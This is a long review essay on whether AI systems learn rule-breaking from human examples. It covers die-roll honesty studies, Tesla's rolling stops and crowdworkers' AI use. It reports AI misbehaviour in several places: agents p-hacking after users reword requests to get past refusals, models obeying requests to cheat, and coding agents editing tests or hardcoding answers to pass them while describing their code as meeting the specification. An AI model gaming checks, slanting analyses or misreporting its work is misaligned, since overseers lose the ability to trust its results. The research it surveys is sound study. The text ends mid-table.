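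AI agents sometimes refuse to p-hack, but users can get around this by rewording the request. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a paper on experiments that compare versions of a product, describes a user who asked an agent to look for valid reasons to remove a date from the data. It cites work by Asher and colleagues showing that this kind of rewording can overcome coding agents' refusals. The team behind the system now audits completed sessions for searches across outcomes or time periods, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments that users extend after seeing the results.

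AI agents make it easier to select results because they can run many analyses with little effort. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), each agent chooses how to clean the data and estimate an effect, then gives a verdict and a p-value. Someone who ran 20 such agents and kept the most favourable answer would be p-hacking in much the same way as the researcher with the pill, even if every agent had done an honest analysis.

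These experiments do not show that the systems learned to p-hack from papers. Training on selective research might well lead a model to slant its analysis towards a stated goal, but so might post-training that rewarded answers users liked. All the systems tested had been through post-training, and most of the failures appeared after a user said what they wanted. A better test of imitation would be to train otherwise identical base models on research with different amounts of p-hacking, then have them continue an analysis in which nobody had stated a preferred result. If the models trained on more p-hacked papers produced more p-values just below 0.05, imitation would be the likely cause.

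## Die-roll and shortcut experiments with people and language models

Surveys of scientists depend on what people will admit, and the records of schools, banks and hospitals show only the gaming that left a trace. Experimenters can avoid both problems by giving everyone the same known opportunity to cheat. They have also begun to give language models similar choices, so they can examine whether these models, which are trained on human text, cheat about as often as people do.

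### How a private die roll reveals lying

In the standard task, a participant rolls a die that nobody else can see, reports the number, and receives money in proportion to it, such as $1 for a one and $6 for a six. The experimenter cannot tell whether any single report is true. But honest reports would average about 3.5, so a large group whose reports average well above that almost certainly includes people who lied.

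Researchers convert the average report *m* into a standardised report, which is 0 for an honest group and 1 if everybody claims a six. For averages above 3.5 it is

(*m* − 3.5) / (6 − 3.5)

An average of 4.24 gives 0.74 / 2.5, so the group took about 30% of the extra money it could have gained by lying.

We cannot tell from the average report how many people lied. A standardised report of 0.234 means an average of about 4.09. The group would reach that average if 23.4% of people claimed a six whatever they rolled. One in six of them would have rolled a six, so 19.5% of the group would have lied. The group would also reach it if about 70% of people added one to any roll below six, but then 58.5% of the group would have lied.

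Reports of low numbers give a second estimate, since nobody gains by falsely reporting a one. About 16.7% of people should roll a one, so if only 8% report it, roughly 52% of those who rolled a one must have reported a different number. This is an upper bound on the share of the whole group who would lie, because people who roll a one have the most to gain from lying and people who roll a six have nothing to gain.

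### Most people take less than they could

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. The average standardised report was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Larger stakes made little difference, with maximum gains ranging from a few cents to $50. In nearly all the six-outcome experiments, people reported the second-highest number more often than chance would produce, which suggests that some people lied without claiming the maximum.

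Abeler and colleagues also ran their own experiments to find out why people exaggerate less than they could. Participants exaggerated less when a computer recorded the true outcome, even though they stayed anonymous. The economists concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) covered 565 experiments and 44,050 choices in four kinds of task. One is the sender–receiver game, in which one player tells another which option pays more and may profit from misleading them. Another is the matrix task, in which people report how many number puzzles they solved.

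| Task | Standardised report | Estimated share who lied |
|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | 31% | 30% |
| Die roll | 30% | 52% (upper bound) |
| Matrix task | 17% | 48% |

About as many people seem to lie in matrix tasks as in die-roll tasks, but those in matrix tasks lie by less. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures, and correcting for it lowered the standardised reports for die rolls and matrix tasks. Students made up 63% of the observations, and laboratory studies found more dishonesty than field studies. Even these simple tasks therefore give no single human rate of lying to compare with a model's.

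The coin-flip figures can be used to estimate what share of reported wins are false. Only people who lose the toss have a reason to lie, and about 31% of them do. If 1,000 people toss a fair coin, about 500 lose, and about 155 of those claim a win. Added to the 500 real wins, that makes about 655 reported wins, of which about 24% are false.

A model trained to imitate these reports would also claim too many wins. Text about the task can state the incentive to lie explicitly. *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, a 2023 study of advice and honesty, reproduces advice that participants wrote for people who were about to report a die roll. One participant wrote that "it pays you not to tell the truth".

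### Cheating through a machine

People behave differently when a machine makes the report for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the first, 597 people had ten die rolls to report, for one cent per point. Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. The others gave the job to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

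- When people had to specify which number to report for each possible roll, about 75% were honest.
- When they chose example data to train the machine, about half were honest.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only 12–16% were honest.

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost identically. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to spell out the lie. But some participants may not have thought of their choice as cheating, since turning a dial towards profit is arguably not a clear request for false reports. The researchers found similar results when they reworded the ends of the dial to refer only to how much priority profit should get. This rules out an effect of the particular labels, but doesn't show that participants saw their choice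 as cheating.

The experiment with example data is a small case of imitation learning. Participants chose between the records of an honest player, an occasional cheat and a player who always reported a six. The researchers showed them ten rolls but only five of the reports, to mimic developers who look at only part of a dataset. About half the participants chose a record that contained cheating. Demonstrations of gaming can therefore enter training data because somebody prefers the results, even if most people would report honestly themselves.

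The 95% honesty rate seems to conflict with the estimate that up to 52% of people lie about die rolls, but the experiments differ in ways that could affect honesty. Köbis and colleagues paid only a few cents per roll and classified participants individually, so people may have suspected that someone could check. Participants also made ten reports each, and Abeler and colleagues found that repeated reporting was associated with lower claims. The differences in honesty between the ways of giving instructions are more informative than the 95% rate.

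Later experiments used written instructions. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of 390 people asked for some cheating, and they did not ask machines significantly more often than people. Another 975 participants acted as human agents and earned a bonus for following the instructions. According to a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2025), human agents obeyed requests for full cheating 42% of the time, and GPT-4 obeyed them 93% of the time. In a second game, people declared earnings that were subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross, and the figures were 26% for human agents and 61% for GPT-4.

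Three other models also complied with most requests for full cheating on die rolls. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of them, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026. An explicit ban on misreporting worked better than general reminders about fairness and integrity, and it worked best at the end of the user's instructions.

These rates measure how often agents obeyed instructions. GPT-4 and the human agents both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time, so the experiments provide no evidence that GPT-4 preferred to cheat. It refused dishonest instructions much less often than people did. Post-training that rewards models for following instructions could produce that result whatever the pretraining text contained.

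### Shortcuts in words and in code

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) compared the shortcuts models choose in a hypothetical dilemma with what they do as agents. In the first part, seven models faced short workplace dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut. One shortcut was to mark a failing software test as skipped so the results looked clean. Another was to use computing capacity a different team had reserved.

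With no role to play, the models took only one shortcut in 700 dilemmas. The number rose to 64 out of 700 if the prompt told them to assume human impulses, including stress and a drive for self-preservation. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus accounted for nearly all the shortcuts. With the human-impulses prompt, DeepSeek's rate rose from 25% without pressure to 65% under a threat of shutdown.

The second part used 20 small programming tasks that an agent could not complete honestly. Each had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a function for recognising palindromes had to ignore punctuation and capitalisation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The prompt told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Ozer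 and Nti counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the tests or wrote code that satisfied the faulty test.

| Model | Chose the shortcut in a dilemma | Cheated on a coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 200 | 103 of 120 (86%) |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 0 of 200 | 83 of 120 (69%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 2 of 200 | 120 of 120 (100%) |
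| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus | 63 of 400 | 161 of 240 (67%) |

The models' answers to the dilemmas predicted their behaviour poorly. Based on the first column alone, GPT-5.6 Sol would have ranked with the two Claude models. The near-zero rate in the dilemmas also depended on their wording. In an early trial, models chose the shortcut in 2 of 136 cases, so the researchers replaced the shortcuts with less clearly wrong ones before the main experiment.

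One extra sentence told agents that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, that they should leave such a test failing, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. With this sentence, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. In the matching runs without it, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time.

This result makes it less clear that "cheating" is the right word for the original runs. The instructions set two goals that could not both be met, and most of the models chose the one that decided whether the task would be accepted. But the models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the runs that counted as cheating, and called the approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in about a third. Only 30% of the final reports explained the conflict clearly. Kimi explained it in 70 of its 83 cases and asked for the test to be corrected,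 which looks more like a judgement about unclear instructions than cheating. Gemini never explained it, and often described its code as if it met the specification.

A note that a human auditor would review every change reduced cheating from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95% to 43% for Kimi, but had little effect on DeepSeek and Qwen. Across the five models in the original plan, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. People also exaggerate less when a computer records their die rolls, so two of the models resembled people in how supervision affected them.

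Ozer and Nti also counted the excuses in the models' answers to the dilemmas. Under the human framing, answers that chose a shortcut averaged 3.23 of the justifications that criminologists have catalogued in human offenders, such as blaming circumstances or denying any harm, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. The researchers think the models probably learned these excuses from human text. That is likely, but a model could learn the excuses from text and acquire its tendency to take shortcuts in some other way. No people attempted the coding tasks, so there is no human rate for comparison.

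### Motives that people name and a model leaves out

The explanations a model gives for human conduct can also differ in frequency from those people give. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. In different versions, the employee keeps quiet or reports them to the company, the regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, 201 people explained in their own words why he acted that way. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, a Google model with downloadable weights, complete a sentence about his motive 100 times for each version.

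In all four versions, people named a hostile motive, such as revenge or a wish to embarrass the colleagues, more often than the model did. People named one in 8.5–16.3% of answers, depending on the version, and the model in 0–1%. The human percentages are uncertain because each version had only 47 to 54 human respondents, so each percentage represents roughly four to eight answers.

When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the model named a hostile motive in 55–93% of its answers. A control sentence about moving an armchair left the figure at 0–7%.

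To test whether the model had inferred malice but left it out of its answers, the researchers used a similar story about a doctor who learns of a colleague's false billing. They trained probes, simple statistical tools that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something, and compared the probe readings with the model's own ratings of the doctor's motives. The ratings and readings did not differ significantly for self-interest and intent to harm, so there was no sign that the model was suppressing these motives. For duty and concern for others, the model's ratings were higher than the probe readings.

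The probes could have missed information that the model stores in another form, and Wu and Shi could examine only one model this way. Four Claude models and five others showed a similar pattern in their ratings, attributing less hostility than people did to a whistleblower who reported the fraud.

### Reproduced, held in reserve, or neither

Finished models do not seem to reproduce human rates. In the nearest like-for-like comparison of conduct, human and machine agents received requests to cheat, and GPT-4 complied more than twice as often as people did. In Wu and Shi's comparison, which measured something different, the model named malice far less often than people did.

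Another possibility is that post-training hides the human rate and a suitable prompt brings it back. The increase from 1 to 64 shortcuts in 700 fits this idea, but four of the seven models never chose a shortcut under either framing. DeepSeek and Qwen may also have been playing a part, since a prompt about stress and self-preservation suggests what kind of story to tell. The grudge sentence has the same problem, and nobody gave it to human participants, so there is no human rate to compare with the 55–93%.

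Models can have abilities they do not use by default. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models in a game where an adviser knows something that another player does not, and would benefit if that player overestimated it. Economic theory predicts that the adviser will be deliberately vague, but the models instead added a fixed exaggeration that the other player could easily subtract. When the prompt gave the number of categories the theory predicts, the reasoning models could work out the vague strategy. But using it would have left the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 conditions, so their failure to use it unprompted is not good evidence of restraint.

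The evidence fits "neither" best. A finished model's rate of cheating depends so much on the task and the instructions that it makes little sense to give it one underlying rate. GPT-5.6 Sol took no shortcuts in the dilemmas, but its rate was 86% on the coding tasks and fell to zero there after one sentence was added. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models received a prompt saying that they had publicly announced an action and should now maximise their own outcome. They broke the promise in an average of 56.6% of scenarios.

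People's honesty varies by task too, but the same change can affect models differently. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as a raise. The models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often after reasoning, whereas people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. Rephrasing a dilemma or sampling a new answer also reversed the models' dishonest choices much more often than their honest ones.

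A sentence's effect on a model can depend on where it appears in a conversation. Ozer and Nti gave models a questionnaire about choosing between a small payment now and a larger one later. A sentence about being under pressure raised the models' measured impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when it came after they had answered once. Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer.

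### Why these tests cannot isolate pretraining

These experiments measured cheating only in models that had been through post-training, which can itself produce gaming. Their developers use different pretraining data and different post-training, so the gap between 0% for Claude and 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the coding tasks could come from either.

Base models often cannot do the task, which limits the obvious remedy of testing them. Wu and Shi ran the base version of Gemma on their rating questions. It rated texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite motive nearly the same, so they could not usefully compare it with the finished model.

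Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, avoided this difficulty by asking models to predict choices instead of making them. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. They measured how well the probabilities a model gave to possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", correlated with what people did. The base model did better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained one in 22.

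These games involve bluffing and retaliation. Shapira and colleagues think post-training shifts models towards behaviour that people approve of and away from how people actually behave. The fact that a finished model rarely cheats is therefore weak evidence that its base model would rarely cheat.

The study does not show that base models have learned human rates of cheating. A correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with human choices, but not whether their overall level is right. If people chose an action 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three situations, predictions of 2%, 4% and 6% would correlate perfectly with those rates. The base models' advantage also reversed in games that people played only once, where the post-trained models won about four comparisons for every one they lost. The die-roll task is often a single decision, so it is unclear which type of model would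 predict it better.

Even if a base model matched human die-roll reports, it might not have learned anything general from records of people cheating. Researchers have published many papers about the task, and the model's training text may include the finding that people tend to exaggerate. The model could then reproduce the published averages. As with p-hacking, a better test would vary the training text and keep everything else the same.

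## Rolling stops in human driving and in driving software

Driving is a simpler case of learning from human rule-breaking than language is. A driver makes a rolling stop by slowing down at a stop sign without halting. The car's cameras and speed sensors record the act itself, so it is demonstrated conduct. A rolling stop is not metric gaming, because it raises no score, but most drivers know it breaks a rule. *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, a roadside study in California, notes that the rule appears in the pamphlet given to everyone who wants to take the state's driving test.

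### How often drivers stop

*Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022) reports how drivers in a study of type 1 diabetes behaved at stop signs in Nebraska and Iowa. A reviewer classified 3,004 encounters from in-car video. The drivers stopped fully in 1,140 of them (38%) and made rolling stops in most of the rest.

Two local news sites informally counted how many drivers stopped completely. Streetsblog Chicago's *More video showing drivers are no more likely to stop at signs* (2016) used a reader's video of one four-way stop, where 39 of 61 drivers failed to stop. In Portland, Oregon, an observer for BikePortland (2014) found that 38% of drivers did not stop completely, though every city bus driver did.

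AZBikeLaw's *Stop Sign Compliance*, an annotated list of research, gives lower figures from two studies in the 1980s. In New Zealand, Andrew Gilbey and Kawtar Tani filmed more than 2,000 approaches to a junction with a stop sign, which yielded almost 800 observations (Scoop's *Research shows drivers mimic bad stop sign behavior* (2018)). One in three drivers failed to stop even when another vehicle was approaching, according to Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern* (2018).

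| Study | Sample or condition | Drivers who stopped fully |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2018 | Another vehicle approaching | About 67% |
| Portland, 2014 | Several places and times of day | 62% |
| Nebraska and Iowa, 2022 | 3,004 encounters on video | 38% |
| Chicago, 2016 | 61 vehicles at one junction | 36% |
| McKelvie, 1986 | Stop had to last two seconds | 24% |
| McKelvie and Schamer, 1988 | No other vehicles present | 15% |

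### Why the counts differ

Researchers define a full stop in different ways. McKelvie required two seconds at a standstill, which is stricter than the law and so lowers the share of drivers counted as stopping fully. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, tells its observers to record partial compliance when a driver halts but encroaches on the crosswalk or the painted line. *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* counts a speed of "approximately zero" as a full stop, a faster speed below 5 mph as a rolling stop, and 5 mph or more as no stop. An observer on the pavement might see a car creeping at half a mile per hour as stationary, while a speed log would show it moving.

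Traffic matters at least as much. McKelvie found that most drivers stopped when another vehicle was nearby and only slowed when the road seemed clear, so a count on a quiet street will give a low stopping rate. Drivers' habits and the junction also matter. Researchers at InTrans, Iowa State University's transport institute, found that drivers who had been speeding on the approach were about twice as likely to go through without even a rolling stop. At T-junctions, drivers were 2.3 times as likely to make a full or rolling stop if the junction was lit.

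Gilbey and Tani also found that drivers tend to copy the car in front. Cars in a queue are therefore not independent observations, so 61 vehicles at one junction in Chicago provide less information than 61 vehicles at different junctions would.

### The rolling stop that Tesla's engineers wrote

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which controls the car but requires an attentive driver. On 20 October 2020, Tesla introduced a function it called "rolling stop" in a software update for a limited group of customers who were testing FSD.

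Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes how the function worked. A car could pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach at 0.1 to 5.6 mph without stopping first. It did this only if the driver had enabled the function, the car was already below 5.6 mph, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The system also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

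Claims Journal (2022) reported that drivers had to opt in to a mode called "Assertive" to use Tesla's rolling-stop function, which appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop. Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January, the day after the second meeting. Recall 22V-037 covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla disabled the function with a software update. The company knew of no related crashes, injuries or deaths. But the recall report doesn't give the number of rolling stops the cars had made, so the absence of known crashes is weak evidence about the risk.

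There is strong evidence that engineers wrote this behaviour. Tesla says in its report that the function "is designed to" let the car through without a complete stop, and behaviour a network had learned from footage would not come with its own setting and a fixed limit of 5.6 mph. The recall is therefore not an example of a system learning to break rules by imitation.

The function resembled human driving because it worked only when the road seemed clear, which is also when people tend to roll through. Tesla's engineers may have had human drivers in mind, but the recall report does not give their reasons. Someone watching one of these cars roll through a junction could not have told whether it was programmed to do so or was copying people.

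### Learning to drive from video

Tesla later moved to a system that learns from people. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a drive that Musk streamed in August 2023 from a car running version 12 of FSD. Musk said version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of code for controlling the car and version 12 had almost none. Version 12 had no code for stopping at stop signs. It had learned from video recorded by Tesla cars.

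At one stop sign the car slowed but did not halt, and drove over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had "artificially" trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. The rolling stop is what one would expect if this extra training had not fully overridden what the system learned from imitating human drivers, but a single rolling stop could also have been a misjudgement.

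It is unclear what the 0.5% measures. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk first said barely 5% of drivers stop completely, and that Elluswamy corrected him. The article describes the 0.5% as the share of drivers who come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. If it were instead the share of stops that are complete, it would be one-thirtieth of the lowest rate in the table above.

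The reading in Notebookcheck is easier to reconcile with the other studies. Suppose every driver stops fully 38% of the time, as in Nebraska and Iowa, and each stop is independent of the others. The chance of a perfect record is then

0.38⁵ ≈ 0.8% over five signs, and 0.38⁶ ≈ 0.3% over six

Real drivers have habits, so their stops are not independent, and more drivers would have perfect records than this calculation suggests. Still, a large share of all stops could be complete even if only 0.5% of drivers stopped fully at every sign. Without knowing how Tesla calculated the 0.5% figure, a reader can't treat it as the share of full stops in the company's footage.

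Musk also said that when version 12 made a bad decision in some situation, Tesla gave the network more video of that situation, according to Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk demonstrates Tesla FSD 12 in a live stream on X* (2023). He said that the video needed to come from good drivers, and that Tesla selected it using a combination of ordinary code and AI. He later wrote that only about one mile in 10,000 was useful for training, Teslarati reports. Tesla states in *Article 39*, a document about European approval of FSD, that its network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans".

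These statements do not define a good driver, and someone who drives smoothly and never crashes may still roll through stop signs. They do show that how Tesla selects footage could affect the training data more than how drivers usually behave. If a car records every approach to a stop sign, the raw footage should contain rolling and full stops in the same proportion as drivers make them. If Tesla then keeps one mile in 10,000, the training data could contain almost any proportion.

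### How much weight a rare full stop needs

Suppose that 10% of the recorded stops are complete, and a developer wants complete stops to make up 95% of the training examples. The developer can count each complete stop *w* times. If *c* is the recorded share of complete stops and *t* is the target share, then

*t* = *wc* / (*wc* + 1 − *c*), so *w* = [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *c*) / *c*]

With *t* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.1, this gives 19 × 9 = 171. Among 1,000 recorded stops, the 100 complete ones would count as 17,100 examples, and the 900 rolling ones would count as 900.

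| Recorded stops that are complete | Weight needed for 50% | Weight needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.6 | 31 |
| 10% | 9 | 171 |
| 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 3,781 |

The developer could get the same proportions by discarding rolling stops instead, keeping only about five of the 900. This wastes footage, which matters little to a company with millions of cars. Heavy weighting repeatedly trains the network on the same 100 stops, so it may learn the peculiarities of those junctions.

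A single weight can also leave too many rolling stops at the junctions where drivers roll most often. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 stops happened at busy junctions, where 80 were complete, and 500 at empty ones, where 20 were complete. With a weight of 171, complete stops make up 97% of the weighted examples from busy junctions but only 88% of those from empty ones. A network that imitated these examples perfectly would still roll through about one empty junction in eight. To reach 95% in both places, the developer would need a weight of about 100 for the busy junctions and 456 for the empty ones.

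### Experiments that teach driving models to stop

Developers also need a measure that detects rolling stops. A common way to score a model is to compare the path it predicts with the path the human driver took. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a rolling stop can score well on this comparison, while a proper stop that comes slightly late scores worse despite being safer. The paper proposes separately counting how often a model fails to halt.

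In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether new examples could teach a model to stop. They built simulated junctions from real driving recordings and added stop signs where the originals had no usable ones. A simple program that obeyed the signs then demonstrated complete stops. The researchers also included junctions where the sign applied only to the other road, so that the models would learn when to keep going. They generated 850 events over four rounds, creating more for the conditions in which a model kept failing, and mixed them with ordinary driving data.

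AutoVLA planned a proper stop on 90% of approaches, up from 10%, and ReCogDrive on 67%, up from 0%. The test covered only ten independent approaches, at two junctions where the car had to stop. The low starting rates are weak evidence that the models had copied rolling stops from people, since they may not have learned what an artificially inserted sign required.

Another of the group's experiments shows that training on too many examples of caution can make a model overcautious. The researchers trained ReCogDrive to avoid a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. When they left matching scenes without a pedestrian out of the training data, the model's collision-free rate rose from 75% to 94%, but only because it braked indiscriminately. In scenes with no pedestrian, its progress fell from 67% to 22% of what the demonstrating program achieved. Training almost entirely on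 full stops could likewise produce a car that stops where it has no reason to.

*TrafficSignBench* (2026) tests driving systems on 34 kinds of traffic sign in simulation. Standard planning systems succeeded in 2.9–9.0% of tests. Training on expert demonstrations raised one system, PlanT-2, from 5.9% to 72.3%. Most of its remaining failures came from missing the destination, and it disobeyed a sign in 3.4% of tests. Its success rate fell to 15.4% when the researchers removed the information about which sign was present, so it had learned to respond to particular signs rather than just to drive cautiously.

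### Traffic violations in 2025 and 2026

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The agency said that in some incidents FSD's commands caused a car to break traffic law. Most reports involved cars that ran red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. The agency later asked Tesla for information that included details of the feature that responds to traffic lights and stop signs (NHTSA).

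The 58 incidents amount to about two per 100,000 vehicles, but this is not a violation rate, because most came from drivers' complaints and the total number of miles driven with FSD is missing. A driver whose car rolled gently through an empty junction would have little reason to complain, so complaints probably miss most rolling stops.

The incidents are also poor evidence about imitation. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appeared to have stopped completely before it drove into the junction. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the system had trouble there more than that it had learned from people to run red lights in general.

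NHTSA had four active investigations into FSD and Tesla's older Autopilot system in May 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026). In September, Lambert (2026) reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on in a fatal crash in New Jersey, though it was unclear whether the system was FSD or Autopilot. The following month, NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives a total of about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. The agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

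### The case for driving like a person

Some researchers think that automated cars should copy human driving even where people bend the rules. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* measured how people drove set routes in Los Angeles and found clear evidence that many of them made rolling stops. It suggests using such data to make automated cars drive more like people, for example to avoid rear-end crashes. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through may not brake in time if it stops. Tesla makes a broader argument in its document on European approval, complaining that the rules prevent FSD from performing "intuitive and safe actions" it has learned.

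The argument about rear-end crashes is plausible, but the Los Angeles study proposes human-like stops without testing whether they reduce crashes. Any benefit would have to outweigh the danger from crossing traffic, and Tesla acknowledged in its recall report that entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. An automated car could also warn the driver behind by braking earlier and more gradually, without breaking the law. If drivers copy the car in front, as Gilbey and Tani found, automated cars that rolled through would encourage others to do the same, and cars that stopped might discourage it.

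The case for keeping rolling stops in the data is stronger when the aim is to predict other drivers, as the Los Angeles study also suggests. Drivers break other rules too. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that only a little over half of drivers in data from the self-driving car company Waymo kept strictly to the rule on safe following distance. Prediction software that assumed everyone obeyed the rules would often be wrong. A recording of a rolling stop can therefore be useful for training that software even if it is a bad example for the software that controls the car.

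## Paid workers who cut corners when producing training data

Unlike the drivers in Tesla's footage, many people produce training data deliberately, as paid work. They write example answers for a model to imitate, rank the model's answers, or label text and images. Their income often depends on how fast they work and whether they pass quality checks. This gives them metrics to game, and work produced this way can end up in the training data.

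### Pay, time limits and checks

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes one such job at OpenAI. Contractors read a real user's message to ChatGPT, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several possible answers. Developers can use such ratings as the scores in reinforcement learning.

Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI, times its workers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, people who exceed a task's time limit can abandon it or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, they earn nothing if the extra time also runs out. One British worker earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of tasks but nothing for 12 hours of training, so he averaged about $11.25 an hour.

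Suppose a worker earns a fixed amount per item. An honest item takes *T* minutes, a gamed one takes *t*, and a check rejects gamed items with probability *c*. If rejection is the only penalty, gaming pays more per minute when

(1 − *c*)/*t* > 1/*T*, which is the same as *c* < 1 − *t*/*T*

If a shortcut takes a quarter of the time, a worker paid per accepted item earns more per hour by using it as long as checks catch fewer than 75% of the gamed items. The threat of dismissal makes gaming riskier, though less so for someone who can easily get another account.

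Workers can also adapt to the checks. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that reviewers on OpenAI projects look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. An internal document tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the workers, who could then hide these signs.

### A summarising task in 2023

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first well-known estimate of AI use by such workers. The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. They offered $1 for a summary of a medical abstract, which they expected to take about four minutes. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers produced 46 usable summaries.

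The researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and on 320 that ChatGPT wrote. The classifier was 99% accurate on test examples. Of the 46 new summaries, it gave 21 a probability above 50% of being AI-written, and 15 a probability above 98%. The estimate that 33–46% of the summaries involved a language model comes from these two cutoffs. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence intervals extend as low as 20% for the stricter cutoff and as high as 61% for the looser one.

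The researchers also logged keystrokes and pasting. Workers typed five summaries without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human at the stricter cutoff. This is a weak check, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human summaries would still get all five right about 17% of the time. Better support comes from 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract. The classifier flagged ten of them, which suggests that workers had pasted from a chatbot rather than from the abstract.

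The instructions did not mention language models, so the 33–46% is a rate of use, not of cheating. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), came closer to measuring rule-breaking. It repeated the task in July 2023 on Prolific, a similar site aimed at researchers. About a third of 168 workers used a model when the instructions did not say whether they could.

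The researchers then split 720 workers among nine versions of the task. The estimated rate of AI use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 24.0% when the researchers directly asked people not to use AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate fell to about 16% when they also showed the abstract as an image or disabled copying and pasting. The most reliable evidence, such as text from ChatGPT's web page, pointed to 31 workers, but only 11 of them admitted using a model when asked.

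### Surveys in 2025

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who copied survey text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere. Pasting does not prove AI use, since some people write their answers in another program. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 45% of participants copied or pasted, which Xu and Malkin treat as an upper bound on AI use.

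| Platform and date | Task and instructions | People | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, June 2023 | Summary, AI not mentioned | 44 | 33–46% |
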